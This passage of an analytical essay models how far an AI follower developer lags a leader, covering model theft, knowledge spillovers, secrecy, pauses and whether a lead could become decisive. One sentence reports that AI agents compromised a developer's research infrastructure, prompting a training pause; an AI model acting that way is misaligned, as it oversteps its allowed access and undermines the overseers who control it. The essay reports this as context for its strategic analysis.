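Stealing the leader's newest model would help a follower more than renting it. With the model's trained parameters, the follower could use it without limits or supervision and would immediately have an AI research assistant as good as the leader's. It would still need enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas. Without the methods that produced the model, it might also struggle to build a successor while the leader kept advancing. A single theft would close the gap for a few months, though repeated theft could keep the follower close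 for as long as it went undetected.

### Secrecy may matter more than speed

The growth model with spillovers shows roughly how much these things could lengthen the lag. In the earlier example, the follower's own research progressed at half the leader's pace, and spillovers closed 10% of the gap each month. The follower ended up four to five months behind, depending on the scale. The table shows the lag if the leader's pace doubles, the spillovers halve, or both, while the follower's own research continues at the same pace.

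| Leader's pace | Spillovers per month | Lag if the measure grows exponentially | Lag if the measure grows in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10% | 3.9 months | 5 months |
| Doubled | 10% | 4.4 months | 7.5 months |
| As before | 5% | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| Doubled | 5% | 6.5 months | 15 months |

Halving the spillovers lengthens the lag more than doubling the leader's speed does, on either scale. The numbers are illustrative, but a more secretive leader seems to be a bigger threat to followers than a faster one. The lag eventually levels off in every row, and even the worst case is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

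Leaders are already keeping more to themselves. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report, and its stated reason implies that rivals would have learned something useful from them. At the opposite extreme, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that no developer could get ahead if all of them published their findings immediately. Automated research might also reduce spillovers unintentionally. Knowledge spreads when researchers change employers, and if AI agents did most of the work, fewer people might know how it was done. But a follower with its own AI researchers could rediscover a method more quickly once it knew the method existed.

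A leader may also choose to slow down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure. It says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Governments could impose longer pauses. A follower that ignored such concerns would narrow the gap, though it would face the same dangers when its own models became as capable.

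### What would make a lead permanent?

None of this makes a lead permanent by itself. A follower whose lag grows by a few months every year ends up poor relative to the leader, but it still eventually reaches each level of capability. To prevent that, the leader would have to use its advantage against the follower, for example by cutting off its chip supply, damaging its data centres or threatening it into giving up.

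A faster loop makes such action more tempting because the same lead in months becomes a larger gap in capability. If the time horizon doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, a leader six months ahead could do tasks ten times as long as its rival could, rather than three times. Anthropic argues that a government could start using a new hacking or targeting ability within weeks, so even a short lead might have military value.

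Whether such a lead would be decisive depends on weapons, computer security and deterrence, which growth curves don't measure. The rival could attack first, disperse its data centres, or retaliate with weapons that don't depend on AI. Anthropic doesn't predict a final victory, and it warns that calling the competition a race "can give the false impression that there is a finish line".
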